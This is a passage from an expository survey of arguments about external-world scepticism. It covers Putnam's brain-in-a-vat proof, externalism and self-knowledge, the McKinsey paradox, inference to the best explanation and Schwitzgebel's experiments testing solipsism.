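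These changes matter because a brain put in a vat last night would still have words it learned among real trees. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* adds that a brain might also pick up words from the scientist. Putnam's brains have neither connection to trees.

So when a brain in a vat thinks "there is a tree", it is not thinking about real trees. Putnam suggests that it may be thinking about trees "in the image", meaning those in the shared hallucination, or about the electronic impulses that cause its tree experiences, or about the program features responsible for those impulses. The same goes for "brain" and "vat". If the brain thinks "we are brains in a vat", it means, if anything, that they are brains in a vat in the image. That is false, because in the image they are people with arms and legs. Putnam concludes that if we are brains in a vat, our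 sentence "we are brains in a vat" is false. He compares it to "I do not exist", which is false whenever anyone thinks it.

Each of these beings has a brain that causes it to use the word "brain". But that brain causes all the being's words equally, so this gives no reason to think that "brain" refers to it and "cabbage" does not.

A more awkward question is what the brains' words mean. If their word "tree" refers to images of trees, their sentence "we are brains in a vat" is false. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if the truth of their sentences depends on the computer's electronic states, the sentence might be true, because the computer could be in the state that makes it true.

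The British philosopher Crispin Wright avoids having to answer this question. The version of the proof in *On Putnam's Proof That We Are Not Brains-in-a-Vat* (1992) is, slightly simplified:

1. In my language, I can say what a meaningful word refers to by using the word itself, as in "'snow' refers to snow".
2. In the language of the brains in the vat, "brain in a vat" does not refer to brains in vats.
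3. In my language, "brain in a vat" is a meaningful expression.
4. So in my language, "brain in a vat" refers to brains in vats.
5. So my language is not the language of the brains in the vat.
6. If I am a brain in a vat, then my language, if I have one, is theirs.
7. So I am not a brain in a vat.

Like the cogito, the proof works only in the first person. Wright imagines that he is a brain in a vat in a vault of the British Museum. A visitor who read his proof could not conclude from it that Wright had a body, only that whatever Wright meant by "I am not a brain in a vat" was true.

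### Knowing what one's own words mean

Brueckner objected to the fourth step. If I do not know whether I am a brain in a vat, I do not know what "brain in a vat" refers to when I use it. So I may be able to show that my sentence "I am a brain in a vat" is false without knowing what I have shown.

Wright replies that a person can know what a name refers to without being able to identify its bearer. For example, someone can know that "the Scarlet Pimpernel" refers to the Scarlet Pimpernel without knowing who he is. Similarly, someone can know that "snow" refers to snow without being able to tell which kind of stuff snow is.

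This seems right about the fourth step, but it makes the second harder to defend. If I may always say that my word "brain" refers to brains, whichever language I am speaking, then I should also say that it refers to brains if I am a brain in a vat. That contradicts the second step, at least as it applies to me. To choose between the second step and the claim that I may always say this, I have to rely on what I believe about brains, computers and how people come to refer to things.

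Putnam said his argument was neither purely empirical nor purely a priori (knowable without evidence from the senses). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends a reading on which the argument starts from our ordinary beliefs and shows that the brain-in-a-vat story cannot overturn them. Someone who had suspended all such beliefs would have no reason to think that a brain in a vat could have experiences. Aristotle thought the brain cooled the blood, and it took investigation to discover that it is the centre of the nervous system. As Putnam later put it, the sceptic's talk of brains and computers is "simply stolen from our world picture".

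On this reading, the proof is a good reply to a sceptic who begins with neuroscience and then asks us to doubt it, but a much weaker one to Descartes, who needed no facts about brains to imagine a deceiver. Wright thinks the hypothesis of Descartes' demon is presumably self-defeating in the same way as the vat hypothesis. But arguing for this would also require a theory of how thoughts come to be about things, and someone who has given up every doubtful belief has given up the evidence for that theory.

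### Recent vats and a trip to another Edinburgh

Even if Putnam's proof is sound, it applies only to brains that have always been in vats. If someone put my brain in a vat last night, my words still mean what they meant yesterday, so "I have hands" is false and "I am a brain in a vat" is true. Wright makes the same point about the supposition that I am dreaming now, so the proof does not answer the Now Dreaming Doubt.

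He shows why no adjustment to the proof will help. He imagines that Twin Earth is a real planet and that he is afraid someone will secretly move him there. After about ten years there, his word "Edinburgh" would refer to the city on Twin Earth. He could then reassure himself by reasoning, "In my language, 'Edinburgh' refers to Edinburgh. In the language of people who have lived on Twin Earth for ten years, it does not. So I have not lived on Twin Earth for ten years."

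He could use this proof at any time, and its premises would always be true. But after ten years on Twin Earth he would mean something else by it. It would show that he was not on the planet he now called "Twin Earth", which could by then be the planet he had come from, so he could not learn from it that his original fear had come true.

Some philosophers, including Putnam, think that because nobody has the technology, we can dismiss the possibility that we were recently made into brains in vats, but Pritchard's reply to that kind of answer applies here too.

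Wright argues that the lifelong vat differs from the Edinburgh case because a lifelong victim never had an earlier, undeceived thought that the proof now fails to address. Brains in a vat could produce the same words but could not have the thoughts those words express for us. He calls the proof a transcendental argument that works, but says it does not dispose of the nightmare in the way we would like.

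The American philosopher Thomas Nagel argues that a sceptical worry remains even if a brain in a vat cannot think that it is one. He says the sceptic should then replace "perhaps I am a brain in a vat" with "Perhaps I cannot even think the truth of what I am". This worry can be stated without words for vats or computers. Joshua Thorpe and Wright have since stated it in general terms, saying that there may be facts that would matter enormously to us if we knew them, but that involve things we cannot refer to.

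Gary Ebbs argues that an externalist cannot make sense of the idea that some truths are as far beyond us as ours are beyond a brain in a vat. Learning a new language, such as Danish, may give us new concepts, but Danes live in the same space and time as we do and deal with mostly the same things. To imagine truths that far beyond us, we would have to imagine people applying words to objects that we could not describe in terms of anything in space and time. He says we have no way to do this if thoughts depend on causal contact.

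This shows that we cannot say in detail what we might be missing, which Nagel had already conceded, but not that we are missing nothing. A brain in a vat could reason the same way in its own language about its own "Danes" and still not know about the machinery that sustains it.

### A lifelong simulation

The American philosopher Donald Davidson held that we should interpret people so that most of their beliefs come out true. On his view, when a brain in a vat thinks "there is a tree in front of me", its thought is about what the computer stimulating it is doing, and is true as long as the computer is sending the right impulses.

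The Australian philosopher David Chalmers defended a similar conclusion in *The Matrix as Metaphysics* (2003) and *Reality+* (2022). He argues that someone who has always lived in a computer simulation has mostly true beliefs about tables, trees and fires. If physicists found that particles consist of something more basic, nobody would conclude that there were no tables. Likewise, if we found that everything around us consisted of computation in some machine, we would have learned what tables are made of, and they would still exist.

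Unlike Putnam, Chalmers does not need to prove that we are not in a simulation. If he is right, the closure argument fails for the simulation hypothesis, because Descartes could be holding a sheet of paper even if he were in a simulation.

Chalmers' view works best when the simulation contains a whole world, with trees that go on growing when nobody is looking. If the computer produces only one person's experiences, that person's belief that other people have feelings may well be false. Someone who entered a simulation last week still has beliefs about the trees outside it. The view also resembles Berkeley's account of the fire, and some people will feel that they have lost what they wanted to know about. Chalmers' argument shows that we are less deceived than we might think if a computer has always produced our experiences, but it does not show that anything exists outside the mind.

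### Thoughts that verify themselves

Putnam's proof assumes that I know what I am thinking when I ask whether I am a brain in a vat. Burge defended a kind of self-knowledge that externalism seems to leave intact. Suppose Oscar judges:

I am thinking, with this very thought, that water is wet.

To judge "I am thinking that water is wet", Oscar has to think that water is wet, so the judgement is true whenever he makes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Externalism and Self-Knowledge* compares this to writing, since anyone who writes "I am thinking that water is wet" has also written "water is wet". "Thinking" here means only having the thought in mind, so Oscar's judgement could be true even if he doubted that water is wet. He could not be sure in the same way that he believed water is wet.

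Burge's judgement adds to the cogito by also specifying what the thought is. Externalism gives Oscar no reason to worry that he is mistaken, because whatever makes his thought a thought about H₂O also makes his judgement about that thought a judgement about H₂O. His double, whose thought is about XYZ, correctly judges that he is having a thought about XYZ.

But a person may make a true judgement of this kind without being able to tell which thought it is about. Suppose someone moves Oscar to Twin Earth in his sleep, and nothing seems different to him. At first his word "water" still refers to H₂O, but after years of drinking XYZ and talking about it with his neighbours, it refers to XYZ. At every point Oscar can judge "I am thinking, with this very thought, that water is wet", and he is always right. Yet his thought has changed without his noticing. If someone told him that a switch had happened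 but not when, he could not work out by reflection which thought he was having.

Paul Boghossian, another American philosopher, argued that Oscar therefore never had the knowledge in the first place:

1. If Oscar has forgotten nothing, he still knows whatever he knew before the switch.
2. Oscar has forgotten nothing.
3. After the switch, he does not know that he was thinking that water is wet.
4. So he did not know it before the switch either.

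Burge rejected the third step, holding that memory preserves the earlier thought. Others reject the first step, because a person can lose knowledge without forgetting anything. In a well-known example, a driver sees a barn and knows that it is one, but loses that knowledge when he enters a district full of fake barns, because he can no longer rule out that the one he saw was a fake. Peter Ludlow suggested that Oscar's memories change with his surroundings, so when he tries to recall a thought about H₂O, he recalls one about XYZ.

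Boghossian's argument does not prove that Oscar never knew his thoughts, but the switch does limit what Oscar can learn from Burge's judgement. Oscar can tell a thought about water from one about coffee, but not from one about XYZ. His judgement is true on both planets because each planet determines its content, so he can't tell from its truth which planet he is on.

### From the armchair to water

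McKinsey published his argument in *Anti-Individualism and Privileged Access* (1991). It concerns what someone can know "from the armchair", meaning by reasoning and introspection, without investigating their surroundings. In its simplest version it goes:

1. I am thinking that water is wet.
2. If I am thinking that water is wet, then there is or was water in my surroundings.
3. So there is or was water in my surroundings.

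I can know the first premise by introspection, as Burge's judgement seems to show. I can know the second by thinking about Twin Earth, which seems to show that Oscar could not think about water if there were none. I should then be able to deduce that water exists. That would take me from the cogito to the external world without relying on God, lasting objects or the senses. McKinsey thought it absurd that anyone could learn that water exists in this way.

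Many philosophers attack the second premise. Burge imagined a chemist in a world without water who worked out that hydrogen and oxygen could combine to form H₂O, and who could then think about water. Someone might also acquire the concept from other people. So I may be able to know by reflection alone only that there is water, or a community that talks about it, or someone who has theorised about it. Brueckner thought that externalism might support only the weaker conclusion that something physical exists, though even that would refute a solipsist.

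Another difficulty is that the word "water" might not refer to anything. On Dry Earth, an imaginary planet otherwise like ours, people share a hallucination of seeing and drinking water. They use the word just as we do, and nothing seems different from the inside. If they have a concept that applies to nothing, I need some way of knowing that mine is not like theirs. Boghossian thought that externalists could not easily say what such a concept would be. Our concept of water seems simple, whereas a concept of something that doesn't exist, such as a unicorn, seems to be built out of descriptions, like "horse with a horn". Whether the same brain state was a simple concept or a compound one would then depend on the planet, which he found very strange.

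### Where the reasoning goes wrong, if it does

Boghossian treats the argument as a reductio of combining externalism with armchair knowledge of one's thoughts. If the two together imply that a person can discover that water exists without investigating the world, at least one of them is false, though the argument does not show which.

McKinsey chooses to restrict self-knowledge. In *Externalism and Privileged Access are Inconsistent*, he gives the example of Laura, who is thinking that a man named George is inarticulate. He argues that a name like "George" has no descriptive meaning and contributes only the man himself, so it follows logically that if Laura is thinking this, George exists. She can't know by reflection alone that George exists, so she can't know by reflection alone that she is thinking that he is inarticulate. She can still know the features of her thought that don't depend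 on anything outside her.

This suits Descartes, who did not say he could be sure, while doubting, that he was thinking about a particular lamp. But it leaves the argument with nothing to start from, because the features Laura can be sure of are by definition the ones that imply nothing about the world.

Wright and the British philosopher Martin Davies accept that I may be justified in believing both premises and that the conclusion follows from them. They deny that the argument gives me any justification for the conclusion that I did not already have. They call this a failure of warrant transmission, using "warrant" for whatever entitles a person to a belief. An argument transmits warrant if someone could come to be justified in believing its conclusion for the first time by reasoning from its premises. Transmission is different from closure. An argument that includes its conclusion among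 its premises satisfies closure, because anyone justified in believing the premises is justified in believing the conclusion, but it never transmits warrant.

McKinsey's argument has a less obvious fault. I am entitled to say that I am thinking about water only if I may assume that I am not on Dry Earth, where my word "water" would refer to nothing. So I have to take it for granted that there is water before I can use the first premise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wright thinks we are normally entitled to assume this without evidence, much as courts presume innocence, but lose the entitlement if a reasonable suspicion arises.

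Putnam's proof seems to escape this objection. A brain in a vat still has thoughts, even if they are not the ones we would have, so I can trust that my words mean something without first assuming that I am not in a vat.

In *Contrastive Self-Knowledge and the McKinsey Paradox* (2015), Sarah Sawyer finds two faults with the diagnosis. First, she agrees that my thought is about water only if certain background conditions hold, but it does not follow that I must first be justified in believing that they do. Second, if I am entitled to assume without investigation that there is water, then I have armchair knowledge of the world, even if I did not get it from the argument. The second objection seems strong if the aim is to avoid McKinsey's absurd conclusion. But Wright's reply still damages the argument when it is used against the sceptic, because the entitlement lapses when someone raises a serious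 doubt, and the sceptic has already raised one.

Sawyer had earlier accepted the conclusion. In *Privileged access to the world* (1998), she argued that externalism and armchair self-knowledge are compatible and that, in a sense, each of us has privileged access to the world. By 2015 she held instead that to know something is always to know it rather than something else. On this view, I know that I am thinking that water quenches thirst rather than that coffee does. But I do not know that I am thinking this rather than having the corresponding thought on Dry Earth, so I cannot infer that there is water.

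Thorpe (2022), in *Merely superficially contingent a priori knowledge and the McKinsey paradox*, returns to her first view and explains why it is less surprising than it sounds. He borrows an example from the philosopher Gareth Evans. Suppose I decide to use the name "Julius" for whoever invented the zip. I then know, without research, that if anyone invented the zip, Julius did. This is contingent, since someone else might have invented it. But I know it only because of how I gave the name its meaning, and I learn nothing from it about who Julius was.

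Thorpe thinks that "there is or was water in my surroundings" works the same way. If externalism is true, my word "water" refers to whatever stood in the right causal relation to my use of it, so the sentence is almost certain to be true. But I can deduce almost nothing from it. Without using my senses, I can't tell whether water is H₂O, XYZ or a feature of a computer program, or even whether it is wet. So I can't deduce that I am not a brain in a vat, although I am not one if water is what I take it to be.

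Thorpe adds that, for all I can know without empirical investigation, "water" might refer to ideas in Berkeley's sense or to arrangements of my own sensory experiences. If he is right, a solipsist could accept McKinsey's argument and its conclusion, and take "water" to name a pattern in his own mind.

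## The external world as the best explanation of experience

Even a solipsist who takes "water" to name a pattern in his own experience can ask why his experience has that pattern. Most people would answer that there is water and that it causes what they see and taste. The argument from best explanation treats this answer as a hypothesis and conscious experience as the data it has to explain. Its defenders claim that the external world explains the data better than any rival does, which gives us reason to believe in it but does not prove that it exists. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning inference to the best explanation. For example, a man who finds paw prints in the snow and his bin on its side infers that a fox has been there, though a neighbour could have faked the evidence.

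Descartes considered an argument of this kind, that having a body best explains his power to picture triangles, but set it aside because it made the existence of bodies only probable. A probable conclusion falls short of perfect knowledge, but it may be enough for someone deciding whether to believe in ordinary objects such as tables. It would also answer the underdetermination argument, which assumes that we have no better reason to believe in the paper we seem to see than in a deceiver who causes the experience.

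### Russell's cat

In *The Existence of Matter*, a chapter of *The Problems of Philosophy*, Russell asks whether sense-data, his name for the colours, sounds and feelings of hardness that a person is immediately aware of, are signs of anything else. If he sits at a dinner table with nine other people, he knows of them only through his own sense-data. He therefore cannot use the fact that they all seem to see the same tablecloth as evidence until he has shown that something besides his sense-data exists.

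Russell therefore looks for evidence in his private experience, using a cat as an example. He sees the cat in one part of the room and later in another. If the cat is real, it walked across while he was not looking. If it is only a set of sense-data, it stopped existing when he looked away and then came into existence somewhere else. A real cat would also explain why it seems hungry between meals, since a patch of colour cannot be hungry. Russell finds it even harder to believe that people who seem to speak to him are not expressing thoughts. He concludes that real objects give the simpler account, but admits that the argument is weaker than he would like and leaves "a slight doubt derived from dreams".

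In *Experimental Evidence for the Existence of an External World* (2015), Eric Schwitzgebel and Alan Moore found two faults with Russell's argument that a physical world is the simplest explanation of experience. They thought it odd to call a world of billions of people and far more things simpler than one stream of experience. They also pointed out that a hungry cat, Russell's example, can appear in a dream. Russell had already answered the point about dreams by saying that science can more or less explain them if there is a physical world. But a solipsist can offer an equally rough explanation, that the cat is a projection of himself and he knows about hunger from his own case.

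Their objection about numbers depends on what one counts. The solipsist believes in fewer things than Russell, but he must accept many separate facts about when certain colours vanish and reappear. Russell can derive most of these from a few facts about cats. Scientists often accept more things to leave fewer facts unexplained. Russell does not show that they are right to do this, or that the practice also applies to the existence of the world as a whole.

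### A hyacinth on a disk

The sceptic can do better than the solipsist by supposing a deceiver who keeps careful records. A computer might hold a file for each ordinary object and a rule about files for each law about objects, and so keep track of where the cat is and when it last ate. Carter, in *Abduction, Skepticism, and Indirect Realism*, discusses Vogel's reply in *Cartesian Skepticism and Inference to the Best Explanation* (1990). Vogel conceded that the computer hypothesis can copy the whole structure of the ordinary explanation, so Russell's general appeal to simplicity cannot decide between them. But he argued that the copy must be a longer explanation, because the things in it lack the properties they imitate. Being a sphere explains why a sphere behaves like one, but if something that is not a sphere behaves that way, more explanation is needed.

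Vogel's example is a hyacinth that someone seems to see beside their door. In the ordinary world, the hyacinth has a location. In the computer, a file about a hyacinth has a "pseudo-location", which is whatever physical feature of the file makes the flower appear to be by the door. This might be a set of coordinates written in the file.

No two objects ever seem to be in the same place at the same time. Vogel says that if the objects are real, this needs no explanation, because two physical objects necessarily occupy different places. But if a computer produces our experience and the objects are only files, two files could easily contain the same coordinates. The sceptic must either leave the pattern unexplained or add a rule that no two files share coordinates, which makes the computer hypothesis more complicated than the ordinary one.

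Carter replies that it is not a necessary truth that two objects cannot be in the same place. Physicists learned from experiment that two electrons cannot be in the same state at the same place, and some particles, such as photons, do not obey this principle. If the ordinary hypothesis also needs a law to keep objects apart, it is no simpler than its rival.

The sceptic could also suppose that the computer has one memory cell for each place, which records what is there. A cell can hold only one record at a time, so the machine needs no extra rule. But the sceptic would still have to explain why cells in distant parts of the machine behave as if they stood for neighbouring places. Hasan (2018), in *Skepticism and Spatial Objects*, defends a broader version of Vogel's idea, that a world of objects in space explains the spatial content of visual experience better than sceptical hypotheses can.

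Matthew Gifford objects in *Skepticism and elegance* (2013) that Vogel overlooks the difference between having a property and appearing to have it. A ball's roundness may explain why it rolls, but explaining why it looks round also requires facts about light, eyes and brains, and the person in doubt only has to explain how the ball looks. However, the sceptic also has to explain how files in a computer produce experiences, so the extra steps may not favour either side.

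Even if Vogel is right, the ordinary hypothesis is better only because it needs one fewer rule than the computer hypothesis. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen warned that the best available explanation may be the best of a bad lot, and so still probably false. Carter thinks this is not a serious worry here, because the computer hypothesis is only one rule short of being a good explanation. But it is unclear how much one extra rule should matter in choosing between the two hypotheses.

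### From 99 to 1 to 990 to 1

Probability theory offers a way to work this out. Let *W* be the ordinary world, *D* a deceiver and *E* a person's whole stream of experience. Bayes' theorem implies:

P(*W* | *E*) / P(*D* | *E*) = (P(*W*) / P(*D*)) × (P(*E* | *W*) / P(*E* | *D*))

The left side gives the odds on the ordinary world after the person takes their experience into account. P(*W*) and P(*D*) are the prior probabilities, or priors, of the two hypotheses, meaning how likely each is before the person considers that experience. P(*E* | *W*) is how likely the ordinary world would be to produce exactly this experience, and P(*E* | *D*) is how likely the deceiver would be to do so.

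Suppose the person gives the ordinary world a prior of 0.99 and the deceiver 0.01, so the odds start at 99 to 1. The ordinary world would produce this stream with a probability of 0.01. The deceiver is equally likely to send any of 1,000 streams, so he would send this one with a probability of 0.001. The experience is therefore ten times as likely in the ordinary world, and the odds rise to 990 to 1.

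The sceptic can reply that he meant a deceiver set on sending exactly this stream. This hypothesis makes the experience certain, and so a hundred times more probable than the ordinary world makes it. But there are 1,000 such possible deceivers, one for each stream, and they share the prior of 0.01. Each has a prior of 0.00001, so the odds against this one start at 99,000 to 1. The experience cuts those odds by a factor of a hundred, to 990 to 1 again, because specifying the deceiver lowers the prior by the same factor as it improves the prediction.

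In *Serious Theories and Skeptical Theories*, Huemer (2016) argues in this way that we are probably not brains in vats. He had a computer fill a 1,000-by-1,000-pixel grid with random colours 200 times, and every picture looked like the static on an untuned television. He infers that almost every possible stream of experience would be just as meaningless, so a brain in a vat that could be having any of them would almost certainly not see anything like tables.

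A sceptic will say that the scientists running the vat would not choose the brain's experiences at random. Huemer answers that the scientists would need very particular aims. They might prefer to give the brain constant pleasure, a funny story or the sensation of purple, and few possible aims would lead them to simulate a bland, ordinary life. They would also need nearly perfect equipment and a program longer than any yet written, with no bugs that the brain ever noticed.

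Huemer admits that a real world might be chaotic too, and that accurate perception of it would look like static. So he adds the claim that the world contains lasting objects that obey laws to the ordinary hypothesis. He says this gives the sceptic no advantage, because vats and computers are also lasting, law-governed objects. This seems right about vats, but Descartes' deceiver is a spirit and needs no vat or computer. If the deceiver is the rival, only the ordinary hypothesis has to include an orderly world.

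Huemer can still say that a deceiving spirit might send us any experiences at all. He compares such hypotheses to the suggestion that God pushes the planets along their orbits. That suggestion would have explained any other orbits just as well, so the orbits we observe do not support it. The comparison counts against the deceiver hypothesis but does not show how strongly.

Odds of 990 to 1 against a deceiver may still not entitle anyone to say that there is none. Many people think that someone holding one ticket in a large lottery is not justified in believing that it will lose, however long the odds. Huemer suggests that this is because the holder knows that the same reasoning would lead to a false belief about the winning ticket. But we do not know that similar reasoning about sceptical hypotheses would lead to a false belief about any of them.

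### Where the numbers come from

In the example, the person started with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of the ordinary world, and experience multiplied them by only ten. Someone who started with even odds would end up at 10 to 1 in favour of the ordinary world, and someone who started at 99 to 1 in favour of the deceiver would still think the deceiver almost ten times as likely. The factor of ten came from the assumption that the deceiver is equally likely to send any of his 1,000 streams, not from experience. If he favoured ordinary-looking streams enough to send this one with a probability of 0.01, the experience would not change the odds.

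The argument therefore depends on judgements of probability made before consulting experience. Many philosophers doubt that such judgements can be reasonable. They would say that we know from long experience of coins that a coin lands heads half the time. Huemer replies that nobody can see or hear a probability, so we must infer it from what we observe. But that inference is reasonable only if we already have reason to think that the observations make the conclusion more probable. These inferences cannot go back forever, so if any judgements of probability are reasonable, some are reasonable without evidence.

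Huemer points out that a sceptic who rejects all judgements of probability has no grounds for calling our belief in tables improbable. This is a good answer to a sceptic who claims that our ordinary beliefs are unjustified. It is less helpful to someone who merely wonders whether they are, since without such judgements she would have no way of finding out.

Most proposals for setting priors use a principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. The results can depend on how one divides up the possibilities. Suppose a man travels 100 miles in somewhere between one and two hours. If every duration is equally likely, the probability that he took less than an hour and a half is one half. If every speed between 50 and 100 miles an hour is equally likely, the probability is two thirds. Huemer prefers two thirds, because the man's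 speed explains how long he took. He admits that he has no complete rule for choosing between ways of dividing up the possibilities, but argues that the natural ways of dividing up a vat's possibilities all favour the ordinary world.

Bradley (2021), in *Objective Bayesianism and the Abductivist Response to Scepticism*, grants principles of this kind to the anti-sceptic to see how much they can establish. One argument he considers is that there is a simplest theory but no most complicated one, since something can always be added. The probabilities of all the theories have to add up to one, so they must shrink as the theories get more complicated. Bradley applies this to a series of worlds. The simplest contains no simulations, the next contains a simulation, the one after that contains a simulation within a simulation, and so on. The world with no simulations gets the highest prior.

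Another argument concerns the number of versions each theory has. If there is one universe, Newton's laws either hold in it or do not, which gives two versions. If there is a universe with a simulated one inside it, there are four, because the laws may hold or fail in each universe. Bradley supposes that the two theories are equally probable, so each one-universe version gets a probability of a quarter and each two-universe version gets an eighth.

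Bradley uses the same arguments to explain the appeal of a story by the German philosopher Hans Reichenbach. People are confined for life inside a huge cube of white cloth. Birds fly outside, and a ghost has arranged mirrors so that each bird casts one shadow on the ceiling and a matching one on a wall. Reichenbach thought the prisoners, who see these shadows, could reasonably infer that there are birds. They are like someone who seems to see a ball and, on reaching out, seems to feel one. On Bradley's account, the prisoners should prefer one bird to two separate causes for each pair of shadows, because one cause is simpler and leaves fewer possibilities open.

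But Bradley finds that these arguments give only modest support to the existence of an ordinary world. That hypothesis is more probable than any one sceptical hypothesis but less probable than all of them together, so it could be the most likely single hypothesis and still probably be false. He concludes that scepticism remains a serious alternative.

The arguments may not help much against a solipsist. Every sceptical world in Bradley's series contains a whole universe and something more. A lone stream of experience contains much less than a universe, so if the simplest theory is the one with the fewest things in it, solipsism ought to have the highest prior. To avoid this result, the anti-sceptic has to measure simplicity differently, perhaps by the number of laws or unexplained facts, and give a reason to think that theories that are simpler in that sense are more likely to be true.

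Someone who doubts the external world cannot find this reason in the frequent success of simple theories in the history of science, because that history is part of the external world. Carter discusses a related charge, that any defence of inference to the best explanation will be circular because it will use that same kind of inference. He does not think this is decisive, because the same problem affects every basic rule of reasoning. No argument will persuade a person who doubts all reasoning, but someone may accept ordinary scientific reasoning and doubt only that anything exists outside their experience.

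### Primes, lists and speed chess

Schwitzgebel took up the position of such a person for a day to test solipsism by experiment. He and Moore call their target "radical solipsism", the view that nothing exists except his stream of conscious experience, not even an unconscious mind.

He assumed that he knew what he was experiencing and that he could trust his memories back to the start of the experiments, but not his memories of the day before. He also relied on the usual standards of scientific reasoning and on his ordinary concepts, without assuming that those concepts came from a real world. He wrote of a "seeming" spreadsheet and a "seeming" Alan to avoid assuming that either was real.

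Schwitzgebel looked for signs of something that could reason better than he could, or retain what he had forgotten. He did not rely, as Descartes had, on the fact that sensations come against his will, because a solipsist need not claim to control his experience. When Schwitzgebel willed himself to draw the queen of clubs, he seemed to get the ten of diamonds. But the colours he sees with his eyes closed are just as far outside his control, and they could simply be the way his stream of experience goes.

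His first test used a spreadsheet that he seemed to remember programming to produce four-digit numbers and mark each one as prime or not. He had it produce 20 numbers between 1000 and 4000, leaving out multiples of two, three and five, and gave himself about two seconds to guess whether each was prime. He then looked at the spreadsheet's answers and worked out the correct ones by hand. He guessed 11 right, and the spreadsheet got 19. When he repeated the test with Roman numerals, he guessed 13 right and the spreadsheet again got 19. He later found that he had made an arithmetic slip in each test, so the spreadsheet had been right every time.

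He reasoned that if only his conscious experience existed, the spreadsheet's quick answers should be no better than his own quick guesses. The results suggested that something had done calculations he was not aware of.

Next, the seeming Alan read him a list of 20 three-digit numbers twice. Schwitzgebel recalled 7 of them, and picked out 14 when he saw them mixed with 20 others. Alan repeated the test with 20 three-letter groups and a two-minute delay, and Schwitzgebel recalled 8 and recognised 18. Alan then showed him what he said were the original lists. Schwitzgebel thought that if solipsism were true, nothing could have preserved the items he had forgotten, so these lists should match the ones he had heard only as far as he remembered them.

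Schwitzgebel needed a way to check this without relying on the memory he had lost. Alan now revealed the rule behind each list. The numbers were successive digits of 1 divided by 2012, without the zeros at the start. The letters were every other letter of the best-known lines of Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech, leaving out one repeated group. Schwitzgebel confirmed by hand that both lists followed their rules, and they included the items he had recalled. He put the chance that some other simple rule would fit so many remembered items at about one in a million. He concluded that the lists he had heard followed the same rules and so contained the same forgotten items, which something had preserved while he could not.

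Finally he played Alan 20 games of speed chess, with about five seconds for each move. He believed he was bad at chess, and he tried to win. He lost 17 games, won 2, and reached a stalemate in 1. He thought that if his conscious mind were the only one in existence, he should not have lost much more than half.

### What the solipsist can say

Schwitzgebel and Moore consider several replies on the solipsist's behalf. One is that laws might link experiences directly, with nothing behind them. For example, when Schwitzgebel seems to move his eyes to the left, the scene seems to shift to the right. Perhaps it is also a law that when he sees certain numerals, the word "prime" appears next to them. But 1867 and 3023 are prime and 1387 is not, and the two primes look no more like each other than like 1387. The law would have to depend on whether the number is prime, which he did not know when the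 word appeared. Schwitzgebel and Moore find it hard to believe that such a fact could govern his experience directly.

The solipsist could explain the memory tests by supposing that causes can work backwards in time. Schwitzgebel might have invented the rules when Alan seemed to reveal them, and so caused himself to have heard lists that fit them. He and Moore call this a desperate move. Hearing the lists might instead have caused him to see them later, with nothing in between to carry the information, but they think this too would need a strange law, one based on a speech or a fraction he had not recognised in what he heard.

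Schwitzgebel might have lost at chess because he wanted to, but he found no conscious wish to lose, and an unconscious wish would mean that there was more to him than his conscious experience. He might also have dreamed the games, but the chess moves in his dreams are vague or make no sense. Similarly, he could dream that he had proved Fermat's last theorem without dreaming a proof. If a dream did contain clever moves that he understood only afterwards, some unconscious part of him would have to be better at chess than he was.

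Or the solipsist could say that these patterns have no explanation. Schwitzgebel and Moore reply that it is unscientific to give up when a good explanation is available.

These answers are reasonable if solipsism predicts that Alan's wins and the spreadsheet's success are a matter of luck, because the statistics show that luck alone does not explain them. But a solipsist need not predict this. He could say that his experience will always go just as if there were a world of computers and chess players. He would then be copying the ordinary explanation, as the sceptic does.

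In a 2022 draft of *The Weirdness of the World* (2024), Schwitzgebel gives a fuller answer to this. The solipsist can avoid conflict with the ordinary view in two ways. He can predict nothing, but then no experience can support his view as well as it supports a view whose risky predictions come true. Or he can borrow all his predictions from the ordinary view, but then his own view adds only complexity. This is a good reason not to use solipsism as a scientific theory. Whether it is also a reason to think solipsism false depends, again, on whether simpler theories are more likely to be true.

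The assumption that Schwitzgebel knows his own experience is also in some tension with his earlier work, which argued that people are often badly wrong about their own experience. A solipsist could suggest that he consciously worked out the primes without noticing. But missing hundreds of steps of long division would be a much bigger mistake than misjudging how much of one's desk one sees clearly.

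Schwitzgebel and Moore conclude that something exists beyond the stream of experience. They say it could be material or divine, an evil demon, a computer made of ectoplasm, or an unconscious part of Schwitzgebel himself. Most people would not call an unconscious part of their own mind an external world. Descartes tried to show that no unknown faculty of his mind produced his sensations, but Schwitzgebel and Moore do not rule out such a faculty. Their argument is therefore aimed at someone who believes only in his conscious experience, and a solipsist who believes that only his mind exists, including its unconscious parts, could accept all their results.

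Schwitzgebel then tentatively concludes that Alan exists. Alan agrees in a note, but is not sure he should accept that Schwitzgebel exists. He says that, as the better chess player, he seems to be a kind of god in this little world, and so cannot escape solipsism by losing.

The book draft has the same figures but a more cautious ending. Schwitzgebel says that another philosopher might now try to rebuild the familiar world step by step. He draws the opposite lesson, because establishing even this much took many assumptions. He denies that his own present experience is the fixed point Descartes hoped for, like the one Archimedes wanted.

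### Whether anyone reasons this way

Russell acknowledges that people don't come to believe in cats by comparing hypotheses, and he calls the belief instinctive. Carter reports that Ernest Sosa asks what the argument from best explanation is then supposed to show. If it shows only that people could work out that cats exist, their belief is like a guess at a theorem they could prove with enough effort. Schwitzgebel and Moore suggest that people may have implicitly relied on this sort of evidence all along, since everyone can remember being outwitted.

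Sosa also doubts that a person has the right data. To infer that the hyacinth exists, she needs regularities in her experience, such as seeming to see a flower whenever she seems to come back to the door. If she may use only her present experience and what she directly remembers experiencing, she will have very few. If she uses more, she will probably rely on beliefs about doors and flowers, which are what she set out to justify. Schwitzgebel avoided this problem by collecting all his evidence in a single day, but that evidence supports only the conclusion that there is something or other beyond his experience.

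In *Effective Sceptical Hypotheses*, Reynolds argues that Descartes' sceptical stories mislead us into treating perceptual beliefs as inferences to the best explanation, because the stories all offer rival explanations of our experience. He thinks perception justifies these beliefs without any inference, and that the sceptic's rival explanations should not cast doubt on them. If he is right, someone who sees a hyacinth by the door does not have to show that it explains her experience better than a computer file would.

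## Knowing the world without first proving it from within

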